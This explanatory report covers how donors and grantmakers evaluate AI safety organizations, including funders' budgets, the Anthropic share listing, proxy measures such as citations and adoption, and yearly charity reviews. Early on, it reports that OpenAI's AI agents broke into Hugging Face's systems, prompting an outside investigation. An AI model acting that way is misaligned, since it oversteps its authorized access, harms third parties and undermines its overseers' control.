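# How AI safety organizations are evaluated for donors and grantmakers

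## Who funds AI safety work and why it is hard to judge

AI safety organizations are groups, most of them nonprofits, that try to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence will cause severe harm, including human extinction. Their money comes mainly from a small number of wealthy donors and the foundations that give on those donors' behalf. These organizations are hard to judge because they aim to prevent catastrophes, and nobody can count the catastrophes that a group has prevented. People have developed several ways to evaluate them despite this difficulty, including one person's yearly charity review, grant committees, algorithms and forecasts.

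### What the organizations do

Some groups do technical research on how to understand what happens inside an AI model, test it for dangerous abilities, or keep it under control if it misbehaves. Redwood Research is one of these. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other groups work on policy, drafting rules for independent audits or for the export of advanced chips. Advocacy groups try to win over the public and legislators. Training groups, or field-builders, bring in new researchers. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* describes typical examples of their work: workshops, competitions, fellowships and teaching materials. Many organizations do more than one of these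 things. The Center for AI Safety, for example, also does research and advocacy.

### The comparison with GiveWell

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, the best-known charity evaluator of this kind, in 2007. It recommends global health charities based largely on experiments. To test bed nets against malaria, researchers gave nets to some villages and not others, then compared child deaths in the two groups. GiveWell combines results like these with local death rates and the cost of delivering nets, corrects for differences between the trials and the charity's program, and estimates the cost per death averted. For example, with invented numbers, if nets for 1,000 children cost $10,000 and prevent two deaths, each death averted costs $5,000. The corrections require a good deal of judgement, but people continue to count malaria deaths, so later data can show that an estimate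 was wrong.

This way of thinking is now common well beyond GiveWell. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff note that government agencies and foundations increasingly require trials or cost-effectiveness studies in health, education and development. They see extreme AI risk as harder to evaluate because some of the harms may only appear in the future, which leaves the field with little useful feedback on which strategies work. Evaluators also have no death rate to start from and can't observe what would have happened without the charity.

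Smaller incidents give partial evidence. An inquiry like Redwood's can establish how a system failed, and a company can then fix the fault, but the inquiry does not measure how much less likely a catastrophe has become.

It can be unclear even whether AI safety work does good or harm. Such work may speed up the development of AI, whereas bed nets seldom make malaria worse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, was founded in 2000 to accelerate human-level AI. According to Campos and Schiff, it turned to countering the risks in 2005, after its staff realized that human-level AI might do enormous harm.

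### Four basic terms

Funders and evaluators share a small vocabulary, which is easiest to learn from an example. Tidewater, an invented charity, spends $1 million a year writing tests that reveal whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon. It gives the tests to AI companies for free.

Tidewater's theory of change is the chain of steps by which it expects this work to reduce risk. A company adopts the test, the test exposes a dangerous model, and the company holds back a model it would otherwise have released. Suppose a donor puts the chance of the first step at 30%, the second (given the first) at 50%, and the third (given the other two) at 20%. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3%. If each guess is double the true value, the true figure is less than 0.4%, an eighth of the estimate. A donor can check within a year or two whether companies use the test,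 but it is much harder to find out whether a company would have released the model without it.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organization, or without the grant. If a university group would have published an equivalent test a year later, Tidewater's contribution is making that testing possible a year earlier. The same reasoning applies to the donor. If she gives Tidewater $200,000 that a foundation would otherwise have given, Tidewater does the same work it would have done without her, and the effect of her gift is whatever the foundation does with the $200,000 it kept.

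Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, as opposed to the average good done by all the dollars so far. Tidewater's $1 million pays for ten tests a year, an average of $100,000 each. Another $200,000 would pay for two junior researchers, who together would produce one more test. A new donor would therefore pay $200,000 for a test, twice the average, which is why a charity with an excellent record can be a poor choice for the next donation.

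Room for more funding is the amount of additional money an organization could use well, beyond what others will give it. If Tidewater's managers could supervise new staff costing up to $400,000, and other funders will probably give $250,000, its room for more funding is $150,000. This is the easiest of the four to estimate because donors can see budgets and hiring plans. But each donor still has to guess what the others will give, and their decisions may depend on what they expect that donor to give.

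### The funders

The largest funder of AI safety work by far is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), it has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, and in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. It therefore funds AI safety organizations, which cannot report deaths averted, alongside charities that do.

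The table shows giving to AI safety alone, in millions of dollars, as of August 2026. All the figures are rough, and many are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | 400 | 1,000 | Rough projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors whom it advises | 60 | 350 | Estimate: first-half total, doubled |
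| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | Estimate, from a plan to give $1 billion to all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its own endowment and investments | 30 | 100 | Its stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | 35 | 30 | Midpoint of a planned $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 | New in 2026 |
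| Manifund | Many donors, through an open platform | 6 | 6 | First-half total, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | A training group that began making grants in 2026 | 0 | 4 | Plan to multiply its first $400,000 tenfold |

Only one rough figure is available for each of two smaller funds. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has many donors, has raised about $10 million a year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, stood at about $3 million and was in a transitional period that could delay its funding.

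These figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another, and the 2025 total leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving did not make public. Even without those grants, Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the 2025 total. If its staff misjudge a type of work, no other funder in the table has enough money to make up for the mistake.

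A funder controls the money, and a grantee receives it. An evaluator judges organizations or grants to guide someone else's giving. An advisor helps a particular donor decide where to give, and usually does some evaluating too. One organization often has several of these roles. Coefficient Giving employs its own evaluators and also recommends grants to outside donors. Longview designs giving strategies for rich families and runs its own funds, while BlueDot both makes and receives grants. The chain from funder to grantee can be short. For example, Tuna and Moskovitz supply the money, Coefficient's staff investigate Redwood Research, and Redwood gets a grant that Stan put at $36 million.

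### Charities and groups that lobby

American tax law sorts grantees into types that determine who can fund them. A 501(c)(3) organization is a charity in the ordinary sense. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may lobby legislators only within limits and may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, may lobby without those limits and do some campaign work, but its donors generally can't deduct their gifts.

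Private foundations work under tighter rules than individuals do. Good Ventures cannot pay for political campaigns, and it faces severe constraints on supporting lobbying. Individual donors don't face these restrictions, so their money may have more counterfactual impact at a lobbying group than at a research group that the big foundations already support. Coefficient Giving has estimated, based on judgement rather than measurement, that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal spending on AI safety, because they fall outside what Good Ventures is well placed to fund.

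Companies pay for policy work too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) counts the gift as policy spending, not charity. Anthropic described the gift as a way to draw more attention to the policy debate.

### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to find where donations do the most good. The movement has supplied much of AI safety's funding so far. The listing opened three channels for giving, and Canelakes has set out the terms of each.

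The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund has the largest holding. Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its stock, worth about $74 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the next addition at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a wholly owned company rather than a 501(c)(3) so that it can switch between forms of giving. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts and has not published a timetable for paying money out.

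Employees are the second channel. The company matches shares they pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones, and about half the staff take part. TechCrunch estimated that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the match would add roughly $53 billion, both at $95 a share. With the benefit fund, the total was $156 billion. At the November 23 price, the same shares were worth about $144 billion.

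The seven co-founders have also said they will give away 80% of their personal holdings, which comes to another $112 billion at the offer price. This money is the least certain. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

Most of this stock is still restricted. Most holders must wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, though the restriction could end sooner once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The founders must wait up to 365 days from November 18, but part of their stock is eligible for release around day 180. Some employees will give through donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The law doesn't require these accounts to pay out a minimum amount each year, so the shares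 may stay there for years. Money in the accounts must also serve charitable purposes, which makes it a poor source of funding for lobbying groups.

It is also unclear how much money will go to AI safety. Anthropic does its own safety research in-house, and its example for the benefit fund was AI's effect on jobs. Pollard found that global health and animal welfare charities were preparing for the same donors.

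The OpenAI Foundation is another source of money besides Anthropic. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. That may be low, because the stake comes to about $220 billion at the $850 billion valuation OpenAI had reached by the spring of 2026. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated at least $37 billion a year.

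All these sums depend on the share prices of AI companies. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people who know the field how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One cited Claude's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, in which case the older donors' money would shrink along with the newer donors'. The field already lost one major funder in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable fund vanished within months of making its first grants, after people had left their jobs to start AI safety projects.

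### Why demand for evaluation is rising

Several thousand people may soon have large sums to give, and few of them have ever had to compare two AI safety organizations. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious AI safety grant evaluation. Coefficient's technical research team had three grant investigators in late November 2025 and made more than $140 million in grants that year. Tyler John, a former Coefficient employee, recalled regularly seeing proposals that plausibly deserved funding get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to examine them properly.

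More evaluators would probably move more money. Coefficient's technical team tripled in size over about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025. Hazell thinks the good done per dollar stayed about the same as the total grew, which would mean the team had been short of investigators rather than worthwhile projects. The dollar figures support the claim that more staff can move more money, but the claim about good done per dollar rests on the team's own estimates of what its grants achieved.

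A newly rich employee who copies Coefficient's choices will probably make little difference, because Coefficient is likely to fund those groups anyway. To find what the large funders have missed, the donor needs a judgement independent of theirs. Many of the new donors also hold shares in a company that some of the grantees exist to scrutinize, so they have another reason to want an outside opinion.

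## What evaluators measure in place of reduced risk

Evaluators can't observe reduced risk directly, so they rely on proxies such as an organization's papers, its users and the people who run it. Funders' published criteria are largely proxies. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work, which closed in January 2026, lists an applicant's theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, budget and awareness of the project's risks. Staff weigh these "holistically", meaning without a formula. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's *Our grantmaking process* has a similar list.

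A proxy can be informative until funding depends on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The problem is worst when the proxy is easier to improve than the outcome it stands for. A bed-net charity scored on how many children sleep under its nets can hardly raise its score without protecting children, but an AI safety group scored on how many papers it publishes can raise its score by splitting one paper into three.

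### Papers and citations

Research can reduce risk only if somebody learns from it, and a citation shows that another researcher at least noticed it. In *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, Kniejski proposed collecting organizations' papers, citation counts and grants, then comparing groups with similar theories of change. Kniejski argued that citations are easy to count and reflect how much attention a paper gets, but conceded that at worst the comparison would show which groups are good at communicating their findings. Kniejski later dropped the project after concluding from the literature that nobody knows what to do in technical safety research.

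Citation counts also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with risk. ETO's *AI safety*, a set of figures from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers articles from 2019 to 2024. Those with an American author averaged 48.1 citations and those with a German author 32.3, but this gap doesn't show that the American articles reduced risk more. Chinese articles averaged 35.5. China's output grew by 365% over the period, so more of its articles are recent and have had less time to be cited. Young organizations are at the same disadvantage when their citation counts are compared with those of older ones.

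A group can get more citations by choosing fashionable topics, adding a famous co-author or citing its own earlier work. Larks divided output by budget in a series of yearly charity reviews, which corrects for a group's size but not for these tactics.

Evaluators of public communication measure attention, much as evaluators of research count citations. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed measuring quality-adjusted viewing minutes per dollar. They started with YouTube because its figures were the easiest to get, and noted that policy work and technical research are harder to assess. That is a sensible place to start, but a donor who funds only work with good figures will favor videos over policy work and research.

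### Adoption by companies and governments

Adoption is usually better evidence than a citation, because the adopter spends time or money. But for Tidewater, the invented testing charity, adoption was only the first of three steps towards lower risk. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, centers its forecasts for donors on uptake by influential outsiders. It calls this uptake a helpful proxy for impact, but not the same thing.

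Companies also adopt safety work because it improves their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the main alignment technique in use today. It also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, so its wide adoption doesn't show whether it has lowered risk overall. A company might well have developed such a useful method without the charity. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* include the likelihood that very similar work would happen soon without the foundation's grant, and mention commercial value under the same heading.

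Governments can adopt a test without getting much safety from it. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, warns that mandates produce "the appearance of safety rather than the substance" unless official testing covers the right risks and produces results that agencies can compare across models.

Tidewater could raise its adoption figures by making its test easier to pass, since companies will more readily adopt a test that never delays a release. But that test would protect nobody, and it might do harm by falsely reassuring people. The ARM Fund calls this safety-washing and tries to screen it out.

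In *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk*, Brinkman uses "hidden failure" for a project that has users, citations and funding but does no good, or makes matters worse, without its staff realizing. Brinkman cites Holden Karnofsky, a GiveWell co-founder who moved into AI safety and thinks AI safety work is only slightly more likely than not to do good on balance.

### When two proxies disagree

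Suppose two groups, Northgate and Saltmarsh, each spend $1 million a year. Other researchers cite Northgate's papers 600 times, and one AI company uses its methods. Saltmarsh's papers get 60 citations, but three AI companies run its tests before each release. Which group ranks higher depends on whether the evaluator counts citations or the companies using each group's work.

An evaluator who wants a single score has to decide how many citations one adoption is worth. If an adoption is worth 200 citations, Northgate leads Saltmarsh by 800 points to 660. If it is worth 300, Saltmarsh leads by 960 to 900. The ranking changes at 270, and there is no evidence on whether the right figure is higher or lower. All three companies might also have written Saltmarsh's tests themselves within a month, in which case its lead in adoptions means little regardless of how they are weighted.

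### Teams, plans and endorsements

Many grantmakers give more weight to the team than to its output so far, partly because the field changes quickly. In a discussion started by *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025), Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving pointed out that a research area can come in and out of fashion within a few years, and that a group working with one political party may lose much of its value after an election. People with good judgement will notice and change course. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) describes how a grantmaker asks whether the applicant is competent enough to carry out the project and how strongly former colleagues recommend them.

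Very able people can work for years without affecting the risk. Resolution, a large new nonprofit for alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote at its launch that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how companies build the largest models. Resolution had a reason to stress this because it was arguing for a new organization, but it also praised several of those nonprofits.

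An organization can make its team look stronger than it is by recruiting well-known advisers who do very little, or by learning how a funder's staff talk. Coefficient Giving told applicants that familiarity with its general outlook would probably improve their chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. Familiarity sometimes reflects knowledge, but an interviewer can easily mistake a shared vocabulary for good judgement.

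Evaluators use the theory of change to check the plan itself. If nobody can describe a plausible route from the work to lower risk, the work will probably help only by luck. This check is more useful for rejecting projects than for choosing among them. Brinkman notes that experts can often give specific reasons why a project is unlikely to have an impact, even though they can't reliably predict which projects will. A chain of steps with no obvious flaw may still be wrong, and a few days is enough to improve the written version. Extra detail also tends to make a story more convincing, even though, as with Tidewater, every added step lowers the odds that the whole chain holds.

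*GiveWell for AI safety*, the product of about 20 hours' work, used theories of change to narrow a donor's options. Its author sorted organizations by whether they build checks that a model must pass or techniques that help models pass them, and put work aimed at superintelligent systems in a separate category. The resulting list had 13 nonprofits, six of them actively seeking donations, but the author was unsure how to rank the six. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, suggested in Trazzi's discussion that evaluators should state their assumptions, then estimate what an extra million dollars would do if those assumptions held. Donors could then use the estimate that fits their own view of AI.

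When donors can't judge a plan, they often rely on someone who can. Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside AI models during training, got its first grants this way. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland, and knew more about his abilities than an application could show. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) is a retrospective on the grants, written for Manifund, the platform that made them. Richardson did not feel able to judge the research and relied on the team's experience and the support of other respected researchers.

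Expert endorsements are weaker evidence when the experts all know one another. Austin Chen of Manifund described AI safety as a tight-knit field where impressions spread by word of mouth and publishing criticism takes a thick skin. This makes public praise easier to find than public criticism. A commenter on Kim's essay added that people have little incentive to be honest in references, and that someone who worked with a software engineer may not know whether the engineer could run an organization. Applicants can also choose their references, and sociable founders have more people to choose from. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) tells donors that they don't need his approval to support other groups, especially "illegible or obscure" ones.

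### Later funding and the Timaeus calculation

A large later grant reasonably suggests that somebody examined an organization closely and liked what they found, particularly when the grant comes from Coefficient Giving. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff say it has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and has access to private information about grantees. *GiveWell for AI safety* found that would-be donors also worry about any project that the main funders have not supported, although some of those projects may never have applied.

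Manifund has taken this proxy further than anyone else. It gives budgets to experts, whom it calls regrantors, and lets them choose the grants. In August 2023, four regrantors gave Timaeus $143,200 between them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving made two grants worth $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient, the funder's largest AI safety grant to date.

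Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) works out what the first grants would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup:

1. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million.
2. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund treats that as a single funding round and assumes that donors bought the same share of the organization in 2023 as in 2026. On that assumption, the price of a share rose 53-fold ($32 million ÷ $599,700).
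3. The regrantors' $143,200, multiplied by 53, comes to $7.6 million.
4. Manifund's entire regranting budget up to then was $5.2 million, so this one investment would have more than paid it back.

The 20% is a guess, and Manifund meant it to be cautious. Four of the seven founders Resolution named at its launch came from Timaeus, and the other three from the UK's AI Security Institute. The answer is sensitive to the 20% figure and to several other choices.

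| Change to Manifund's calculation | Growth | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| Credit Timaeus with half of the grant | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| Credit Timaeus with 10% | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| Count only the guaranteed part of the grant | 36-fold | $5.16 million |
| Let each later round dilute earlier donors by 20% | 27-fold | $3.9 million |
| Adjust for the growth in Coefficient's giving since 2024 | 9-fold | $1.3 million |

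Only $108 million of the grant is guaranteed. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the other $52 million depends on its hiring and on how much computing power it needs. Without the $52 million, the stake falls just below the $5.2 million budget.

A startup normally issues new shares when it raises money, which dilutes earlier investors' stakes. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept about half of their original stake.

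The last adjustment reflects how much more money Coefficient now has available for grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building were $168 million in 2024 and should exceed $1 billion in 2026, a sixfold rise. That rise explains part of the apparent return on Timaeus. Dividing by six is crude, but a team of the same quality would probably have received a much smaller grant two years earlier.

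A more basic problem is that Manifund's method treats a grant as a valuation. Investors pay for a share of future profits, whereas a grant covers an organization's costs. Resolution will spend its $160 million on researchers and computing. If it could do the same research for $80 million, funding it would be a better use of charitable money, but Manifund's method would show half the return.

Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far, so the size of the grant reflects one funder's judgment. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution describes its research as a set of bets "all of which could fail", so the grant reflects what Coefficient expects from the research, not any reduction in risk it has already achieved. Coefficient presents Resolution as a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the AI Security Institute, so it is hard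 to tell how much Timaeus's record counted in the decision.

The earlier funders' support adds little independent confirmation. Hoogland said Manifund's public grants let other funders see who was backing the work and why, and he was fairly sure this helped him raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. These funders also share many beliefs about AI, including that alignment theory might produce useful results in time, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

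Manifund's credit also depends on what would have happened without it. In 2025 Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway, and that Manifund's contribution was to get it started several months sooner and with more financial security. If Timaeus had an 80% chance of succeeding anyway, the regrantors could be credited with only a fifth of the $7.6 million, about $1.5 million, plus the value of the earlier start.

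Manifund also chose this example after seeing how it turned out. In an appeal for money for its next round, Manifund (2026) argued that a few successes can prove the value of its program because giving is "hits-based", meaning that a handful of grants produce most of the good. It had asked Claude to rank its past grants in hindsight, and the appeal included several of the top ones. One big success can justify many failed grants, but it can also come from luck. If every grant had a 1% chance of a spectacular result through luck alone, a funder that made 100 grants would have a 63% chance of at least one. To show skill, Manifund would need to do the same calculation for all its grants, subtract the harm done by any that backfired, and compare the results with those of similar projects that its regrantors turned down.

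The Timaeus case is decent evidence for the narrower claim that Manifund's regrantors can spot researchers whom other funders will later want to support. They backed the team about two years before the largest funder did, and the founder says their money let him start months earlier.

### Work that the proxies miss

Some of the most useful work may score badly on nearly all the measures above. Suppose a policy adviser persuades officials to drop a dangerous clause from a draft law. The adviser can't publish an account of it or ask the officials for a public endorsement, and the final law contains no trace of the clause. A funder may hear the story in private but will usually have to take the adviser's word for it.

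Evaluators also have difficulty giving credit for negative results. A proof that a popular safety method cannot work might save other researchers years, but it gives companies nothing to adopt. Resolution counts such findings among its goals, and it stays independent of the AI companies partly so that it could speak out more forcefully if it found only obstacles. An evaluator who counted tools in use would record that outcome as a failure.

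Early theory has the opposite problem, since its uses may come later. When Timaeus applied in 2023, its research direction was new, and Richardson thought the grant would succeed if the team found out whether the direction was worth pursuing. The ARM Fund gives credit for this kind of information. When other funders were skeptical, its managers were the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, partly to learn whether such videos could work.

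Evaluations can also leave out shared services. FutureSearch left community resources and awareness projects out of its comparison because its question about adoption didn't suit them. If enough donors chose grants by such measures, organizations would have good reason to move towards work that evaluators can count.

### Judging people and reasoning directly

Evaluators can instead rely on experienced people who read the work, question the applicants and judge for themselves. These people can consider confidential results, recognize a good idea before anyone has used it, and notice when a group is optimizing for a metric. The Long-Term Future Fund relied on this kind of judgement, and when its managers decided to leave, they closed the fund rather than pass its name to a new team. The manager who announced the closure explained that the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's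 judgement, and that the new team should build its own reputation.

Nobody can check such judgement against actual reductions in risk. Coefficient Giving says its staff have learned from more than a decade of watching what impact their grants had. But most of what they could observe was papers, careers, policy changes and adoption, so they trained their judgement on the same proxies it is supposed to improve on. A grantmaker who is wrong about which work reduces risk could spend ten years funding productive, well-regarded groups and become more confident every year.

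Grantmakers can test part of their judgement by writing down, before each grant, what they expect to see two years later, then comparing those predictions with what happened. This would show who predicts well which teams will hire well, publish or find users, but not whether any of that made a catastrophe less likely.

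## Yearly charity reviews by individuals

Small donors can't interview applicants or see confidential results, so some rely on individuals who review the whole field and publish their conclusions. Three reviewers have done this at length. Larks started from research papers, Zvi Mowshowitz from grant applications, and Michael Dickens from an argument about which kind of work could succeed.

### Larks: a year's papers against a year's budget

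Larks published the "AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison" every year from 2016 to 2021 while working an unrelated job. In each edition, Larks grouped the year's papers by organization, gave a short summary and opinion of each paper, and compared each organization's output with its budget. Larks likened the role to GiveWell's and to that of an analyst who studies companies for investors.

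Larks concentrated on papers because they are easier to measure than outreach. Public interest in AI safety was growing, but nobody could tell which group deserved the credit. Larks also thought that progress depended on persuading AI researchers and that political campaigns might antagonize them. In 2018, Larks rated policy outreach to the general public as probably harmful. An advocacy group therefore had little chance of doing well in these reviews.

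Judging groups by past output favors older ones, and Larks thought this was right. In Larks's view, people who know a new group personally should fund it first, and strangers can take over once it has a record, much as a startup moves from early backers to the stock market.

Larks measured how urgently a group needed money by dividing its cash and promised grants by the part of next year's budget that no funder had committed to cover. In the 2018 edition, the results ranged from about half a year at Ought, which studied how to break hard reasoning into small steps, to about two years at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Larks gave little weight to requests for more than a year's reserves, because a year is long enough to raise more and a group with large reserves no longer has to convince donors that its work is worthwhile.

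The 2018 entry on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Seth Baum's small research group, shows how this worked:

1. Larks discussed nine of its papers. Three were about AI, and most of the others covered dangers such as nuclear war and asteroids. Larks thought one, on the long-term paths civilization might take, could become the standard reference on its subject.
2. The institute had spent about $140,000, which comes to $15,600 a paper, or $47,000 for each paper on AI. Larks called its output impressive for the money without working out a figure.
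3. It had about $280,000 in hand. That would last two years at the 2018 rate of spending, but less than seven months at the $500,000 a year it hoped to spend.
4. More money would let its three main staff work full time. Larks considered this a fairly safe way to grow, but warned that small groups often become less productive as they expand.

Counting papers is the weakest part of this review. Adam Gleave, who had given the institute money after winning the right to allocate a pool of donations, advised it to write fewer and better papers. The institute had also given Larks confidential information that may have affected the verdict, so readers could not fully reconstruct it.

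The method did not work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results secret, since some might help people build dangerous AI. It had published almost nothing that year and planned to spend $4.8 million in 2019. Larks saw no good solution. Refusing to fund secret work gives researchers a reason to reveal dangerous ideas, but funding it on trust lets a group that has produced nothing claim that its best work is secret. A few large donors could have read the work and vouched for it, but Larks knew of no such arrangement. Larks had donated to MIRI for years and stopped in 2018 because of the secrecy.

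Larks also reviewed safety papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and called several of them excellent. But both organizations had so much money that a small donor could hardly add anything, so Larks suggested that readers apply for jobs there instead.

Larks used judgement rather than a formula to make the final choice among the groups, and printed the decision in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Readers could form their own view before decoding the decision.

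Larks later gave two reasons for ending the series. It had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work", and Larks couldn't tell how many people it was helping. The reviews got many votes on the forum, but so did posts that took far less effort. Austin Chen of Manifund offered to pay for the past reviews and to commission new ones for 2022 and 2023.

### Mowshowitz: a list of groups worth considering

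Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews draw on applications he reads as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In his first round, in 2021, he struggled to find enough good applicants. By 2024 the applications had more than doubled in number and improved in quality, so he described the groups he liked for outside donors in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024). The 2025 edition combined both years' applications and added some groups that had not applied.

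He lists only groups he would recommend to someone who shares their goals. If he thinks a group is a poor use of the next dollar, or that his full opinion would hurt it, he leaves it out without saying so. Most of the fund's 2024 applicants are not on the list. But he also leaves out groups that ask him to, groups he doesn't know and groups he had no time to investigate, so a donor can't conclude much from a group's absence.

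Each entry has two labels. The first is his confidence that the group is at least a good choice, and he describes even "low" as high praise. This rating often reflects how much time he had to look into the group, and in 2025 he somewhat lowered his confidence in groups he had not looked at since the year before. The second is his estimate of how much money the group could use: under about $250,000, up to about $2 million, or more. He had high confidence in the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, in both editions, but his estimate of its need for money fell from medium to none within a year.

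Mowshowitz tells readers to use their own theory of impact, meaning their view of what needs to change and which methods work. A donor who thinks a group is campaigning for a bad law should not fund it, however highly they rate its staff. He also urges donors to use local knowledge. The most obviously good groups have probably raised their money already, and better-informed funders may have turned down the obvious candidates still looking for it. This risk is smaller when a donor knows why other funders missed a group, for instance because they have never heard of it.

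He departs from the usual advice to think about marginal value. He argues that if donors pay only for what would otherwise not happen, a charity gains by leaving its best project unfunded and asking for help to save it, while a charity that protects its core work loses out. He therefore wants donors to reward good past work as well. This would improve the incentives, but donors who follow his advice will sometimes give to a group that could have managed without the gift.

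There was no 2026 edition. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Giving Tuesday* that he had not had time to renew the list, and he instead gave a shorter update on his top choices, including the new fund Lightcone Commons.

### Dickens: choose the kind of work first

Dickens chose a strategy before he looked at any organization, whereas Larks compared research groups and Mowshowitz left the choice of strategy to his readers. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024), he argued that researchers were not on course to learn how to control superintelligent AI before companies built it, and that regulation to slow the companies down had a better chance of working. He estimated an 80% chance that policy work was more promising than research.

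Dickens illustrated this with a rough model based on voting. In the model, a gift to alignment research matters only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what a solution costs, just as a vote matters only when it breaks a tie. His middle guesses were that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion.

The value of a gift then depends on how uncertain those guesses are. Suppose the uncertainty about the hundredfold gap follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the standard deviation is a factor of ten, a gift is about a seventh as likely to tip the balance as it would be if the middle guesses were equal. If the standard deviation is a factor of two, it is about one four-billionth as likely. Dickens thought his own uncertainty was very wide, so the value of research was not negligible.

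In Dickens's model, a donation to policy work did about three times as much good as one to research, based on inputs he called made up. More pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, while research did more good if the chance of solving alignment without government action was close to 50%. The model is useful for showing what the choice depends on, but it adds little evidence for policy work because Dickens had already chosen policy and would have adjusted the model first if it had favored research.

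He then reviewed 28 organizations, spending an hour or two on each and stopping as soon as he found a reason not to donate. He generally avoided groups that Coefficient Giving had funded, because he thought it preferred respectable groups that played down the risk of extinction. Most of his favorites spoke openly about extinction, worked in the United States and were short of money.

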